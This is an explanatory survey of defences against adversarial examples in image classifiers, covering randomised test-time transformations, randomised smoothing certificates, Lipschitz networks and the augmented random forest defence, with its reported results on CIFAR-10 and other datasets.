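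EOT becomes useful when the randomness is very strong. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet images and ran targeted attacks with ε = 8/255. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, plain PGD worked well if run for enough steps. At 0.5, about 16 times the attacker's budget, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. Both attacks computed 1,000 gradients. Targeted attacks benefited more from EOT than untargeted ones, probably because reaching a particular class requires a more precise gradient.

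Few defences use that much randomness, because an ordinary network can't recognise such noisy images until it learns to ignore the noise. Gao and colleagues prove, for a simple classifier, that the protection shrinks as the classifier learns to ignore the noise.

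## How much robustness can randomness at test time give?

Random transformations seem to give little protection against an attacker who knows the whole system, and much of that protection disappears once the network has learned to classify transformed images well. Gaussian noise is a partial exception because a majority vote over enough noisy copies of an image lets the owner prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label, but that size is small.

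### If the network ignores the transformation

Gao and colleagues start from a simple observation. Write $F(x)$ for the network's label and $t_\theta(x)$ for the copy of image $x$ that the random settings θ produce. The network is invariant to the transformation if

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } x$$

If the network is invariant to the random transformation, the defended system gives the same label as the bare network on every image, including adversarial ones, so the transformation provides no protection. If the network is not invariant, some transformed copies of clean images get a different label from the original, and accuracy usually suffers. Owners deal with this by training the network on transformed images, which teaches it to be invariant.

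Gao and colleagues work this out in a model where each "image" is a single number. There are two equally common classes, −1 and +1, and the numbers in each class follow a bell curve centred on its label, with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier answers +1 whenever the number is above 0. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The classifier is right on Φ(1), or 84%, of the numbers. An attacker who can change each number by up to ε = 0.5 moves it towards the other class, which reduces accuracy to Φ(0.5), or 69%.

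The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1. This moves the class centres to 0 and 2 and widens the spread to √2. If the threshold stays at 0, the classifier gets half of the −1 class right and 92% of the +1 class, an average of 71%. Under attack, it gets 36% and 86% right, an average of 61%.

Retraining on noisy points moves the threshold to 1, midway between the new centres. Accuracy rises to 76% without an attack and 64% under attack. The last step is a majority vote over many noisy copies of the same point $x$. The copies centre on $x + 1$, so most of them lie above 1 exactly when $x$ is above 0, which makes the vote equivalent to the original classifier.

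| | No attack | Correct points that stay correct, ε = 0.5 | All points correct under attack, ε = 0.5 | The same, ε = 1 | The same, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| Noise | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 30.9% |

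Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the second column, the share of correctly classified points that stay correct under attack. By that measure, noise helps at first, but the benefit fades as accuracy recovers. The third column counts all points, as robust accuracy usually does, and by that measure noise only does harm. Noise makes the classifier misclassify many points near the threshold even without an attack. The second column excludes those points, which an attacker could have broken, so the remaining ones look more robust.

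At ε = 1.5 the noise does help on both measures, because the attacker can push most points across the threshold and the noise makes some of the resulting wrong answers correct. Random guessing would do even better, since it is correct 50% of the time under any attack.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem turns this pattern into a general statement about the model. Gao and colleagues define the rate of invariance as the probability that the defended classifier, with its threshold at $k$, agrees with the undefended one:

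$$R(k) = \Pr\big[\mathrm{sgn}(x+\theta-k) = \mathrm{sgn}(x)\big]$$

They prove that the defence provides strictly less robustness as the defended classifier becomes more invariant to recover its accuracy. The proof shows that as $k$ approaches 1, invariance and clean accuracy rise, while the share of correctly classified points that survive the attack falls. A majority vote then completes all three changes.

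The appendix lists four assumptions. The defence only adds a random number to the input. The classifier adapts only by shifting its threshold. It takes a majority vote only after shifting the threshold, and the number of votes is very large. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker's budget is ε = 1, although Gao and colleagues say the argument holds for any fixed budget.

The choice of ε = 1 makes the result look stronger than it is. Under attack, the −1 class is right with probability $\Phi((k-1)/\sqrt2)$ and the +1 class with probability $\Phi((1-k)/\sqrt2)$. These always add up to 1, so exactly half of all points survive wherever the threshold is. The theorem's measure of robustness is therefore

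$$\frac{1/2}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

which falls whenever clean accuracy rises. For this budget, the theorem restates the gain in accuracy as a loss of robustness. The more useful result is that the majority vote returns the original classifier, with its original weaknesses.

The invariance argument also doesn't rule out that retraining a real network on transformed images could make the network itself more robust. The argument compares the defended system with the same retrained network without the transformation, not with the network before retraining. The defended system could therefore be more robust than the original network even though the transformation adds nothing at test time.

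### Experiments on retrained networks

To test the trade-off on images, Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette: adding noise, two kinds of blurring, swirling, coarsening colours and randomly removing some spatial frequencies. The system took a majority vote over 500 copies. The attack was 200 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with ε = 8/255.

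The attack hardly worked on the original network. After the team fine-tuned the network for 30 passes over transformed training images, its accuracy without an attack rose above 90%, but the same attack succeeded on nearly every image. Robustness had already dropped a lot before the network recovered most of its accuracy, so stopping the training halfway wouldn't have kept both.

The team repeated the test with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, using 100 steps of targeted PGD with 20 draws per step and the same ε. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on a scale from 0 to 1.

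| | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training on noise | 23.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Accuracy after | 83.6% | 77.9% | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| Attack success before | 52.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success after | 63.1% | 29.5% | 18.1% | 12.3% |

The 0% success rates in the third row don't show robustness. With ten classes, an accuracy of 10.1% is about what guessing would achieve, and an attacker can't use the image to change the output of a network that no longer responds to it. Training on noise made the classifier useful again, but also made it possible to attack.

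But the last row suggests that retraining doesn't remove all the protection. Among the retrained networks, the attack's success fell from 63.1% to 12.3% as the noise increased, while they still classified more than half the images correctly without an attack. The drop may be partly due to weakness in the attack, which was targeted and had to estimate gradients through strong noise. But some of the protection is probably real, because a network whose predictions stay stable under heavy noise can't also be sensitive to every tiny change. BaRT's mixture of blurs and swirls didn't have this effect.

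Gao and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness of random transformations to the errors the transformations introduce. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, they say, but it changes how the network responds to small perturbations. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a blog post about the same research, they report no evidence that these defences work in the white-box setting, except for randomised smoothing. They suggest using randomness differently, for instance by splitting the task into independent parts, such as frequency bands of a speech recording, so that an attacker has to defeat every part.

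They also apply the argument to DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. Adding the noise reduces invariance, and removing it restores invariance. If the removal were perfect, the system would be no more robust than the bare classifier. They couldn't finish the evaluation needed to test this prediction, because attacking a single batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours. However, they point out that DiffPure's designers used only 100 attack steps with 20 to 30 draws each, fewer than it took to break some simpler defences.

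### Choosing a network at random

A system can also leave the image unchanged and pick one of several networks at random for each query. Earlier researchers had reported that choosing randomly between two adversarially trained networks gave a robust accuracy about 15 points higher than using one. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that this gain came from evaluating the networks with an attack poorly suited to random selection.

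The earlier evaluation ran PGD on the average loss over the networks, which is EOT without sampling error. This attack can still miss adversarial examples. Suppose an image is at (0, 0) and the attacker can move it by an L2 distance of up to 1.2. One classifier is wrong when the first coordinate reaches 1, and the other is wrong when the second coordinate reaches 1. Following the average gradient moves the image diagonally to about (0.85, 0.85), which fools neither classifier. Moving it to (1.2, 0) fools the first, so a system that picks between the two at random is wrong half the time.

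In effect, PGD attacks an averaged classifier that the system never uses. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC that takes the individual classifiers into account. They prove that, for linear classifiers that all start out correct, ARC finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists. On CIFAR-10, with five network architectures, ARC reduced the robust accuracy of the random pair below that of a single adversarially trained network. Exact gradients of the average loss therefore don't guarantee a good attack on a randomised defence.

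### Noise that comes with a proof

Another way out of this contest is to prove that no attack within a certain size can work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, did this for Gaussian noise. (This is Jeremy Cohen, not the Cohen of Cohen and Giryes.) Their method takes any classifier $f$ and replaces it with the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

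$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each pixel value gets its own random number with standard deviation σ. Suppose $f$ labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "cat", and $p$ is more than half. Then $g$ answers "cat" for every image within an L2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ below it.

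The proof is based on the worst possible $f$. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and when the attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ. The only assumption about $f$ is that it gives the wrong label to a share $1-p$ of the original cloud. These errors do the most damage at the points whose probability grows by the largest factor after the move, which are the ones furthest in the direction of δ. The worst $f$ therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on the near side.

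For a share $p$ of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the image. The attacker's move brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by the length of δ. The share of copies labelled "cat" is then

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, "cat" still gets at least 63% of the copies, however $f$ behaves. If the attacker moves it by 0.7, that guaranteed share drops to 32% and the proof no longer applies. We can't prove a larger radius without knowing more about $f$, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond this one.

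The theorem makes no assumptions about $f$, which can be a network of any size or one followed by a random forest. The theorem doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. But the guarantee is only useful if $f$ classifies noisy images correctly. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 length of about 14, which is about 24 times the radius of 0.58. Cohen and colleagues therefore train $f$ on noisy images.

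This fits the one-dimensional model. If the classifier answers +1 above 0, noise centred on zero leaves the point $x$ on the correct side with probability $\Phi(|x|/\sigma)$, and the formula gives a radius of exactly $|x|$, which was already the distance to the threshold before adding noise. Cohen and colleagues likewise prove that smoothing doesn't change the answers of any linear two-class classifier, and that the certificate equals the true distance to the boundary. For a neural network, whose boundary is irregular, the vote can also remove nearby pockets of wrong answers. Even then, the radius is large only if the network is already nearly invariant to the noise.

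### The number of copies

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many have that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p$ that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and return the label and radius. Otherwise abstain.

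The second step uses fresh copies because the label that won the first count tends to have an inflated share in that count.

Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies come out as "cat". The lower bound on $p$ is then about 0.989, and the radius falls only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.57. With 99 cats out of 100 copies, the bound is about 0.91 and the radius is 0.34. The sample size also limits the largest radius the system can certify, even when every copy gets the same label. For σ = 0.25, the limits are:

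| Copies, all with the same label | Largest certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026), which looks for a way to avoid this sampling, gives a figure of over 1,500 hours of processor time for 50,000 images. Getting a label without a radius is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies. Accuracy was then 65%, but the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%.

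### What an L2 radius covers

The attacks on the earlier defences mostly used an L∞ budget, against which an L2 certificate gives only a weak guarantee. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.74, three times the radius of 0.58 in the example. The certificate therefore doesn't cover that budget, though it does cover any L∞ change of up to $0.58/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.7/255.

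An attack outside the certified radius may still fail. Cohen and colleagues ran a PGD-style attack on their smoothed ImageNet classifier and found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of images, and within twice the radius for 53%. The classifier's true robustness lies between the lower limit given by the certificate and the upper limit given by the attack.

The translation is worse for larger images because the maximum L2 length of an L∞ change grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so a budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to about 12. For ImageNet, the table shows certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius. The later figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*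 (2025), which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

| L2 radius | L∞ budget it guarantees | Cohen and colleagues | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3/255 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 37% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 1.0/255 | 29% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 19% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 12% | 0% |

This is a large improvement at small radii. The zeros probably appear because a sample can certify only a limited radius at one noise level, and more noise would allow larger radii. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level separately for each radius. Even so, a radius of 1.0 gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes every pixel value by one brightness step. It does cover larger changes to fewer pixels, such as 25 steps in each of 100 pixels.

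Such conversions from L2 are nevertheless competitive. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes earlier work that used them to reach state-of-the-art certified L∞ robustness. Certified protection is therefore still limited against the budgets that attackers of test-time defences typically use.

### Other recent certified methods

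With a single noise level for all images, raising the noise gives larger certified radii but causes more mistakes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) instead chooses the noise level for each image. Because an attacker could change the image to make the system pick a different level, the method also smooths this choice and certifies it with its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the chances of error add up. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, it raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. These are relative gains, so 20% would turn an accuracy of 40% into 48%. Classification takes about 60% more computing than standard smoothing.

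*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a locally linear version of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy and almost ten times faster certification than standard smoothing.

Certificates don't require randomness. Suppose no score of a network can change by more than $L$ times the L2 length of the change to the image, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If the top score is ahead of the next by $m$, no change shorter than the radius $m/(2L)$ can alter the label, because each score moves by less than $m/2$. With $L = 1$ and a lead of 1.2, the radius is 0.6. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that computing the radius takes only one pass through the network, but that for an ordinary network the easily computed value of $L$ is usually so large that the radius is tiny.

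Researchers therefore build networks with a small known $L$. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales such networks to between one and two billion weights. It reports certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1, with no sampling error. The owner has to train a special network, so this method can't protect an existing one.

### Why ordinary test-time augmentation has no certificate

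Randomised smoothing closely resembles test-time augmentation in that both classify many random copies of an image and take a vote. Smoothing yields a proof of robustness because the owner knows exactly how the noise is distributed, and because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap. With σ = 0.25 and two images 0.5 apart, the two distributions of noisy copies share about 32% of their probability, so the behaviour of $f$ on one limits its behaviour on the other.

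Random rotations don't have this property. Every rotated copy of an attacked image contains the rotated perturbation, so it generally matches no rotated copy of the clean image. The network could classify all the clean copies correctly and all the attacked ones wrongly, so even a unanimous vote on the clean image would not guarantee correct classification of nearby images. The same is true of resizing, flipping and JPEG compression.

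Adding Gaussian noise to the mixture isn't enough either, unless the system accounts for sampling error. Ordinary test-time augmentation uses perhaps 20 copies of the image and returns the class with the most votes, even if the vote is 11 to 9. With 20 noisy copies and the same 0.1% error limit, Cohen and colleagues' procedure would abstain unless at least 18 agreed.

An attacker can also try to make the system abstain. A perturbation within the certified radius can still bring the vote so close to a tie that the system keeps abstaining, leaving the user with no label rather than a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius in which the correct class keeps a clear lead.

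## How does the augmented random forest work, and what did it report?

The augmented random forest (ARF) makes 256 randomly transformed copies of an image, runs them through an unchanged network, and gives all the logits to a random forest, which predicts the class. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and Giryes report that it raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 77.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about one point. Most of that gain comes from the copies, and the forest adds only a little. The attack in these tests did not account for the copies or the forest, and attacks designed to do so were much more successful.

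The idea behind ARF is that an attack may succeed on one image while the images close to it still hold enough information to recover the correct label. The copies are a random sample of those nearby images.

### Making the copies

Every copy goes through the same steps with new random settings. For CIFAR-10, Cohen and Giryes do the following:

1. Change the colours, in random order: multiply the brightness by 0.6 to 1.4, the contrast by 0.7 to 1.3 and the saturation by 0.5 to 1.5, shift the hue by up to 0.06, and raise every pixel value to a power between 0.7 and 1.3.
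2. Pad the image to 64 by 64 pixels by repeating its edge pixels, which gives the next step something to fill the corners with.
3. Rotate it by up to 15 degrees either way, shift it by up to 2 pixels horizontally and vertically, and zoom by a factor of 0.9 to 1.1.
4. Blur it slightly.
5. Cut out the centre, which restores the original size.
6. Flip it left to right, half the time.
7. Add a little Gaussian noise.

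They borrowed most of these transformations from research on training networks with few or no labels, and made the ranges so wide that people start to struggle with the images. They tested ARF on three more datasets: CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). SVHN images are never flipped, and Tiny ImageNet images can shift by up to 4 pixels.

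Some of ARF's transformations probably disrupt a perturbation much more than others. Multiplying the brightness by 0.7 shrinks a change of 8 brightness steps to 5.6, but it shrinks the rest of the image equally, so the perturbation keeps its shape. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found that changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer adversarial examples than blur and noise did. But ARF's blur and noise are very mild. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.005, or 1.3 brightness steps out of 255, which is a fiftieth of the 0.25 in the earlier randomised smoothing example. The blur has a width of at most half a pixel, and in half of the copies it is so narrow that each pixel keeps over 99% of its own value. A rotation of 15 degrees moves a pixel at the edge of a CIFAR-10 image by about 4 pixels. The rotations, shifts and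 zooms therefore probably disrupt the perturbation most, although Cohen and Giryes did not test them separately.

### From 2,560 logits to one label

The network returns ten logits for each copy of a CIFAR-10 image, so one image becomes 256 × 10 = 2,560 numbers. For CIFAR-100 there are 25,600, and for Tiny ImageNet 51,200. Write $l_{i,c}$ for the logit of class $c$ on copy $i$. With the summed logits described earlier, the label for $N$ copies is

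$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{N} l_{i,c}$$

Cohen and Giryes test this rule on its own, so readers can tell what the forest contributes. ARF replaces the sum with a forest of 1,000 trees that takes all 2,560 numbers as input.

The earlier example with four copies shows how a forest could do better than a sum. Suppose this time that the correct label is "dog" and that the perturbation survives only in the first copy. The summed logits wrongly give "cat", by 11 to 9, because the first copy has a cat logit of 8. A forest could instead have four trees that each use one copy and vote "dog" if its dog logit is above 1.5, and "cat" otherwise. The dog logits are 1, 3, 2 and 3, so "dog" wins by three votes to one. It would still win if the first copy's cat logit were 80, because a tree's vote depends only on which side of a threshold a number is on.

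The forest doesn't receive the random settings. The 17th copy may be rotated to the left for one image and to the right for the next, so the forest can't learn to give more weight to the least rotated copies. It can use only the logits to determine which copies are reliable.

### Training the forest

Cohen and Giryes trained the forest on images from each dataset's official test set, which was not used to train the network. This is probably necessary, because a network tends to be unusually confident about its own training images. They held out 2,500 images from each dataset for the final results and trained the forest on the rest, which was 7,500 images each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and 23,500 for SVHN.

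They ran nine attacks on every training image. A tenth, Boundary, was so slow that they ran it on only 750 training images and 250 test images. They then made 256 copies of every clean and attacked image and trained the forest to predict the correct class from the logits. For CIFAR-10, the training set had 7,500 clean images, 67,500 from the nine attacks and 750 from Boundary, or 75,750 examples in total.

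Training the forest took 71 seconds, excluding data preparation. Making 256 copies of one Tiny ImageNet image takes 3.32 seconds, so making them for 75,750 images one after another would take about 70 hours, plus the time to run the attacks. The owner has to do this only once.

Cohen and Giryes point out that the owner needs to store only the logits, which helps if the images are private. However, creating the attacks still requires labelled images, as does adding a new attack to the training data. ARF also learns from 7,500 labelled images that the adversarially trained networks in the comparison don't use. This is a modest advantage, since those networks train on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images.

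### The running cost

For each Tiny ImageNet image, making the 256 copies takes 3.32 seconds, the network takes 250 milliseconds and the forest takes 4 milliseconds. At that rate, the system can classify about 1,000 images an hour. The network accounts for only 7% of the time, although Cohen and Giryes call the method fast because all the copies go through the network in a single pass.

Making the copies is slow because it runs on a CPU. Moving that step to a GPU would probably make it much faster. The network would still have to process 256 images instead of one, which would add more time for a large network than for the ResNet-34 that Cohen and Giryes used in their main experiments.

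### Results on CIFAR-10

The ten attacks are FGSM and PGD with two budgets each, C&W in an L2 and an L∞ version, JSMA, DeepFool, Square and Boundary. DeepFool and Square are untargeted, and the others target a random wrong class. PGD takes 100 steps. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 without an attack and under seven of the ten. Of these seven, FGSM, PGD, C&W L∞ and Square have a budget of ε = 0.031, and DeepFool, C&W L2 and Boundary have none.

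| | No attack | FGSM | PGD | C&W L∞ | Square | DeepFool | C&W L2 | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.9% | 55.3% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 59.4% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Summed logits of the copies | 91.7% | 68.8% | 72.8% | 81.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 88.8% |
| ARF | 93.8% | 70.2% | 77.9% | 85.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 84.4% | 91.2% |
| TRADES | 86.6% | 75.8% | 71.8% | 78.2% | 80.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 22.8% |
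| TRADES with ARF | 84.3% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 80.5% | 80.6% | 69.4% | 68.0% | 81.2% |
| VAT | 94.0% | 70.4% | 20.1% | 49.8% | 81.3% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.2% |
| VAT with ARF | 92.6% | 81.2% | 82.4% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 87.7% | 85.1% | 90.8% |

With 2,500 test images, a figure near 78% can vary by about 1.6 points either way by chance. For the Boundary attack, with 250 images, the margin is about 3.5 points. The difference there between 91.2% for ARF and 90.8% for VAT with ARF is a single image, which is too small to show that either is better.

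VAT with ARF has the best overall results. It loses about two points of accuracy on clean images and keeps more than 80% accuracy under all ten attacks. ARF without adversarial training comes close on most of the attacks.

### Other datasets and larger networks

The same pattern appears on the other datasets, but ARF does not outperform adversarial training on them. These are the results for ResNet-34, with PGD at ε = 0.031.

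| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain network | 94.9% | 74.3% | 97.4% | 59.2% |
| No attack, ARF | 93.8% | 71.5% | 96.9% | 53.4% |
| No attack, TRADES | 86.6% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| PGD, plain network | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| PGD, summed logits | 72.8% | 42.1% | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| PGD, ARF | 77.9% | 47.6% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| PGD, TRADES | 71.8% | 46.4% | 70.9% | 38.4% |
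| PGD, VAT with ARF | 82.4% | 59.9% | 81.9% | 42.0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, ARF lowers accuracy on clean images by six percentage points. With ResNet-50, a larger network, accuracy falls by ten points (64.2% to 54.0%). This drop is smaller than the one with TRADES, but it is still large.

The choice of network matters even more under attack. On CIFAR-10, ARF's accuracy under PGD drops from 77.9% with ResNet-34 to 61.0% with ResNet-50 and 60.5% with ResNet-101, while TRADES scores 70.7% and 68.1% with the two larger networks. Cohen and Giryes say the larger networks follow the same trend. This is true of VAT with ARF, which beats TRADES under PGD in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. ARF alone beats TRADES in only four of them, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34 and CIFAR-100 with all three networks. Under FGSM with the same budget, TRADES beats ARF in all twelve.

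### What the copies add and what the forest adds

On CIFAR-10, summing the logits of the copies raises accuracy under PGD from 0% to 72.8%, and the forest adds another 5.1 points. The forest helps most against PGD. The table shows the average change over all ten attacks and, for comparison, the change on clean images.

| | Copies, under attack | Forest, under attack | Copies, no attack | Forest, no attack |
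|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +50.2 points | +2.7 | −3.2 | +2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | +29.8 | +2.9 | −3.6 | +0.8 |
| SVHN | +44.3 | +1.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | +16.4 | +4.4 | −6.8 | +0.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the forest accounts for about a twentieth of the total gain under attack. It arguably helps more on clean images, where it recovers two of the three points of accuracy lost to the transformations. The average gives every attack equal weight, so including more weak attacks would change these numbers. Still, the copies contribute far more than the forest on every dataset.

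Cohen and Giryes tried other ways of turning the 2,560 logits into a label. Majority voting needs no training. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the logits for each class. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also uses weighted sums, but with weights that make the margin between classes as wide as possible. An SVM with an RBF kernel classifies an input by its distance to stored training examples, so its boundaries can be curved.

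| | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.031 | Average over ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed logits | 91.7% | 72.8% | 81.7% |
| Majority vote | 91.8% | 73.3% | 81.8% |
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 72.3% | 81.2% |
| Linear SVM | 89.4% | 65.2% | 77.3% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 93.5% | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| Random forest | 93.8% | 77.9% | 84.4% |

The linear methods do no better under attack than summing the logits, even though they were trained on attacked images. Summing is itself a linear rule that weights every augmented copy equally, and because the copies are interchangeable, there is no reason to weight one more than another. A method that learns thousands of separate weights will mostly fit noise.

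The RBF machine matches the forest almost exactly, even though it has a smooth output with a usable gradient and the forest does not. The forest's small gain in these tests therefore comes from learning a non-linear rule. The fact that attackers can't differentiate a forest made no difference, because none of the ten attacks tried to. Cohen and Giryes see no reason to prefer the RBF machine, since it takes about as long to run, but one reason might be that a defence with a usable gradient is easier to test properly.

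### How much the settings matter

Cohen and Giryes varied three settings on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 copies per image and the C&W L2 attack. They gave the forest logits, probabilities or the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. They used either the wide transformation ranges listed above or narrower ones, with rotations of up to 8 degrees and brightness factors of 0.8 to 1.2. They tried three levels of noise, including none.

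Across all 18 combinations, accuracy varied only between 83.4% and 85.0% under attack and between 93.0% and 94.2% on clean images. The wider ranges had the clearest effect. With logits and the standard noise, they raised accuracy under attack from 83.7% to 85.0% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.2% to 93.8%. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 0.4 points. The type of input made almost no difference. With wide ranges and standard noise, logits gave 85.0%, the second-to-last layer 84.8% and probabilities 84.7%. The best setting classified one more image correctly than the next best, out of 2,500.

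The C&W L2 attack is a poor choice for tuning, because its perturbations barely cross the class boundary. Perturbations that go further past the boundary might need stronger transformations, which could change the best settings. Cohen and Giryes also seem to have chosen the settings on the same 2,500 images that they used for the main results. This could have inflated the results, but not by much, because the differences between the settings were so small.

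The number of copies has little effect at this level either. Cutting it from 1,000 to 256 lowered accuracy under C&W L2 from 85.0% to 84.4%. Cohen and Giryes tested several numbers of copies, five times each, and chose 256 because accuracy was good and varied little between runs. They found the same on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

### Attacks the forest has not seen

ARF might do well only because the forest has learned to recognise the ten attacks in its training data. To check this, Cohen and Giryes trained new forests, each without one type of attack, and tested each forest on the type it had not seen. For the FGSM test, for example, they left the FGSM examples with both budgets out of the training data.

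The results hardly changed. Under PGD at ε = 0.031, a forest trained without PGD examples reached 78.2% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the original. The largest drop was 0.7 points, for FGSM at ε = 0.031. Averaged over the ten attacks, accuracy was 84.3% instead of 84.4%.

This is good evidence that the forest has not memorised particular attacks, but weaker evidence that ARF can handle new ones, because the attacks that remain in the training data are so similar to the one left out. A forest trained without PGD examples is still trained on C&W L∞ examples with the same budget. More importantly, attacks computed on the bare network all produce the same kind of logits, with the perturbation working in some copies and failing in many. An attack that worked in most copies would produce logits unlike any in the training data.

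The test also raises the question of whether the forest needs attacked images at all. If leaving out PGD makes no difference, leaving out every attack might matter little too, and the owner could skip the most demanding part of the preparation. Cohen and Giryes don't report results for a forest trained only on clean images.

### Does the perturbation survive?

Since the attacker computes each perturbation on the bare network, these tests measure how often a fixed perturbation still works after the transformations. Kurakin and colleagues had a name for the opposite, the destruction rate. Take the images that the network classifies correctly at first and wrongly after an attack. The destruction rate is the share of these that it classifies correctly again once someone has transformed the attacked image:

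$$d = \frac{\text{correct, then fooled, then correct again}}{\text{correct, then fooled}}$$

Kurakin and colleagues tested adversarial images that they had printed and photographed with a phone, as well as images altered artificially, for example by blurring. FGSM examples survived these changes best, and examples from an attack that takes many small steps towards the least likely class survived worst. They describe the perturbations from such attacks as much finer, and fine adjustments are easier to disturb.

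This explains why ARF is more accurate under PGD (77.9%) than under FGSM (70.2%), even though PGD is much the stronger attack on the plain network. The published accuracies give a rough destruction rate for each attack. PGD fools the plain network on every image it originally got right (94.9% of the total), and ARF classifies 77.9% correctly, so the rate is about 82%. FGSM fools the plain network on about 39.6% of images, and ARF recovers a net 14.9% of images, so the rate is about 38%.

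Cohen and Giryes also compare ARF with a majority vote among nine other networks of the same design. They say the comparison favours this ensemble because the attacker has no access to any of its networks. The ensemble changes the network and keeps the image, whereas ARF does the reverse. Under DeepFool the ensemble scores 87.0% and ARF 87.4%, and under C&W L2 they score 83.6% and 84.4%. Changing either the network or the image is enough against attacks this marginal. The ensemble scores only 48.6% under PGD, whose perturbations transfer fairly well to other networks but lose much of their effect when rotated and shifted.

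On SVHN with ResNet-50, PGD at ε = 0.031 reduces the VAT network's accuracy to 0.2%, and adding ARF raises it to 88.0%. PGD finds an adversarial example within the budget for nearly every image, but most of these examples no longer fool the classifier after ARF's transformations. An attack on the bare network can't show whether other adversarial examples would still work against ARF.

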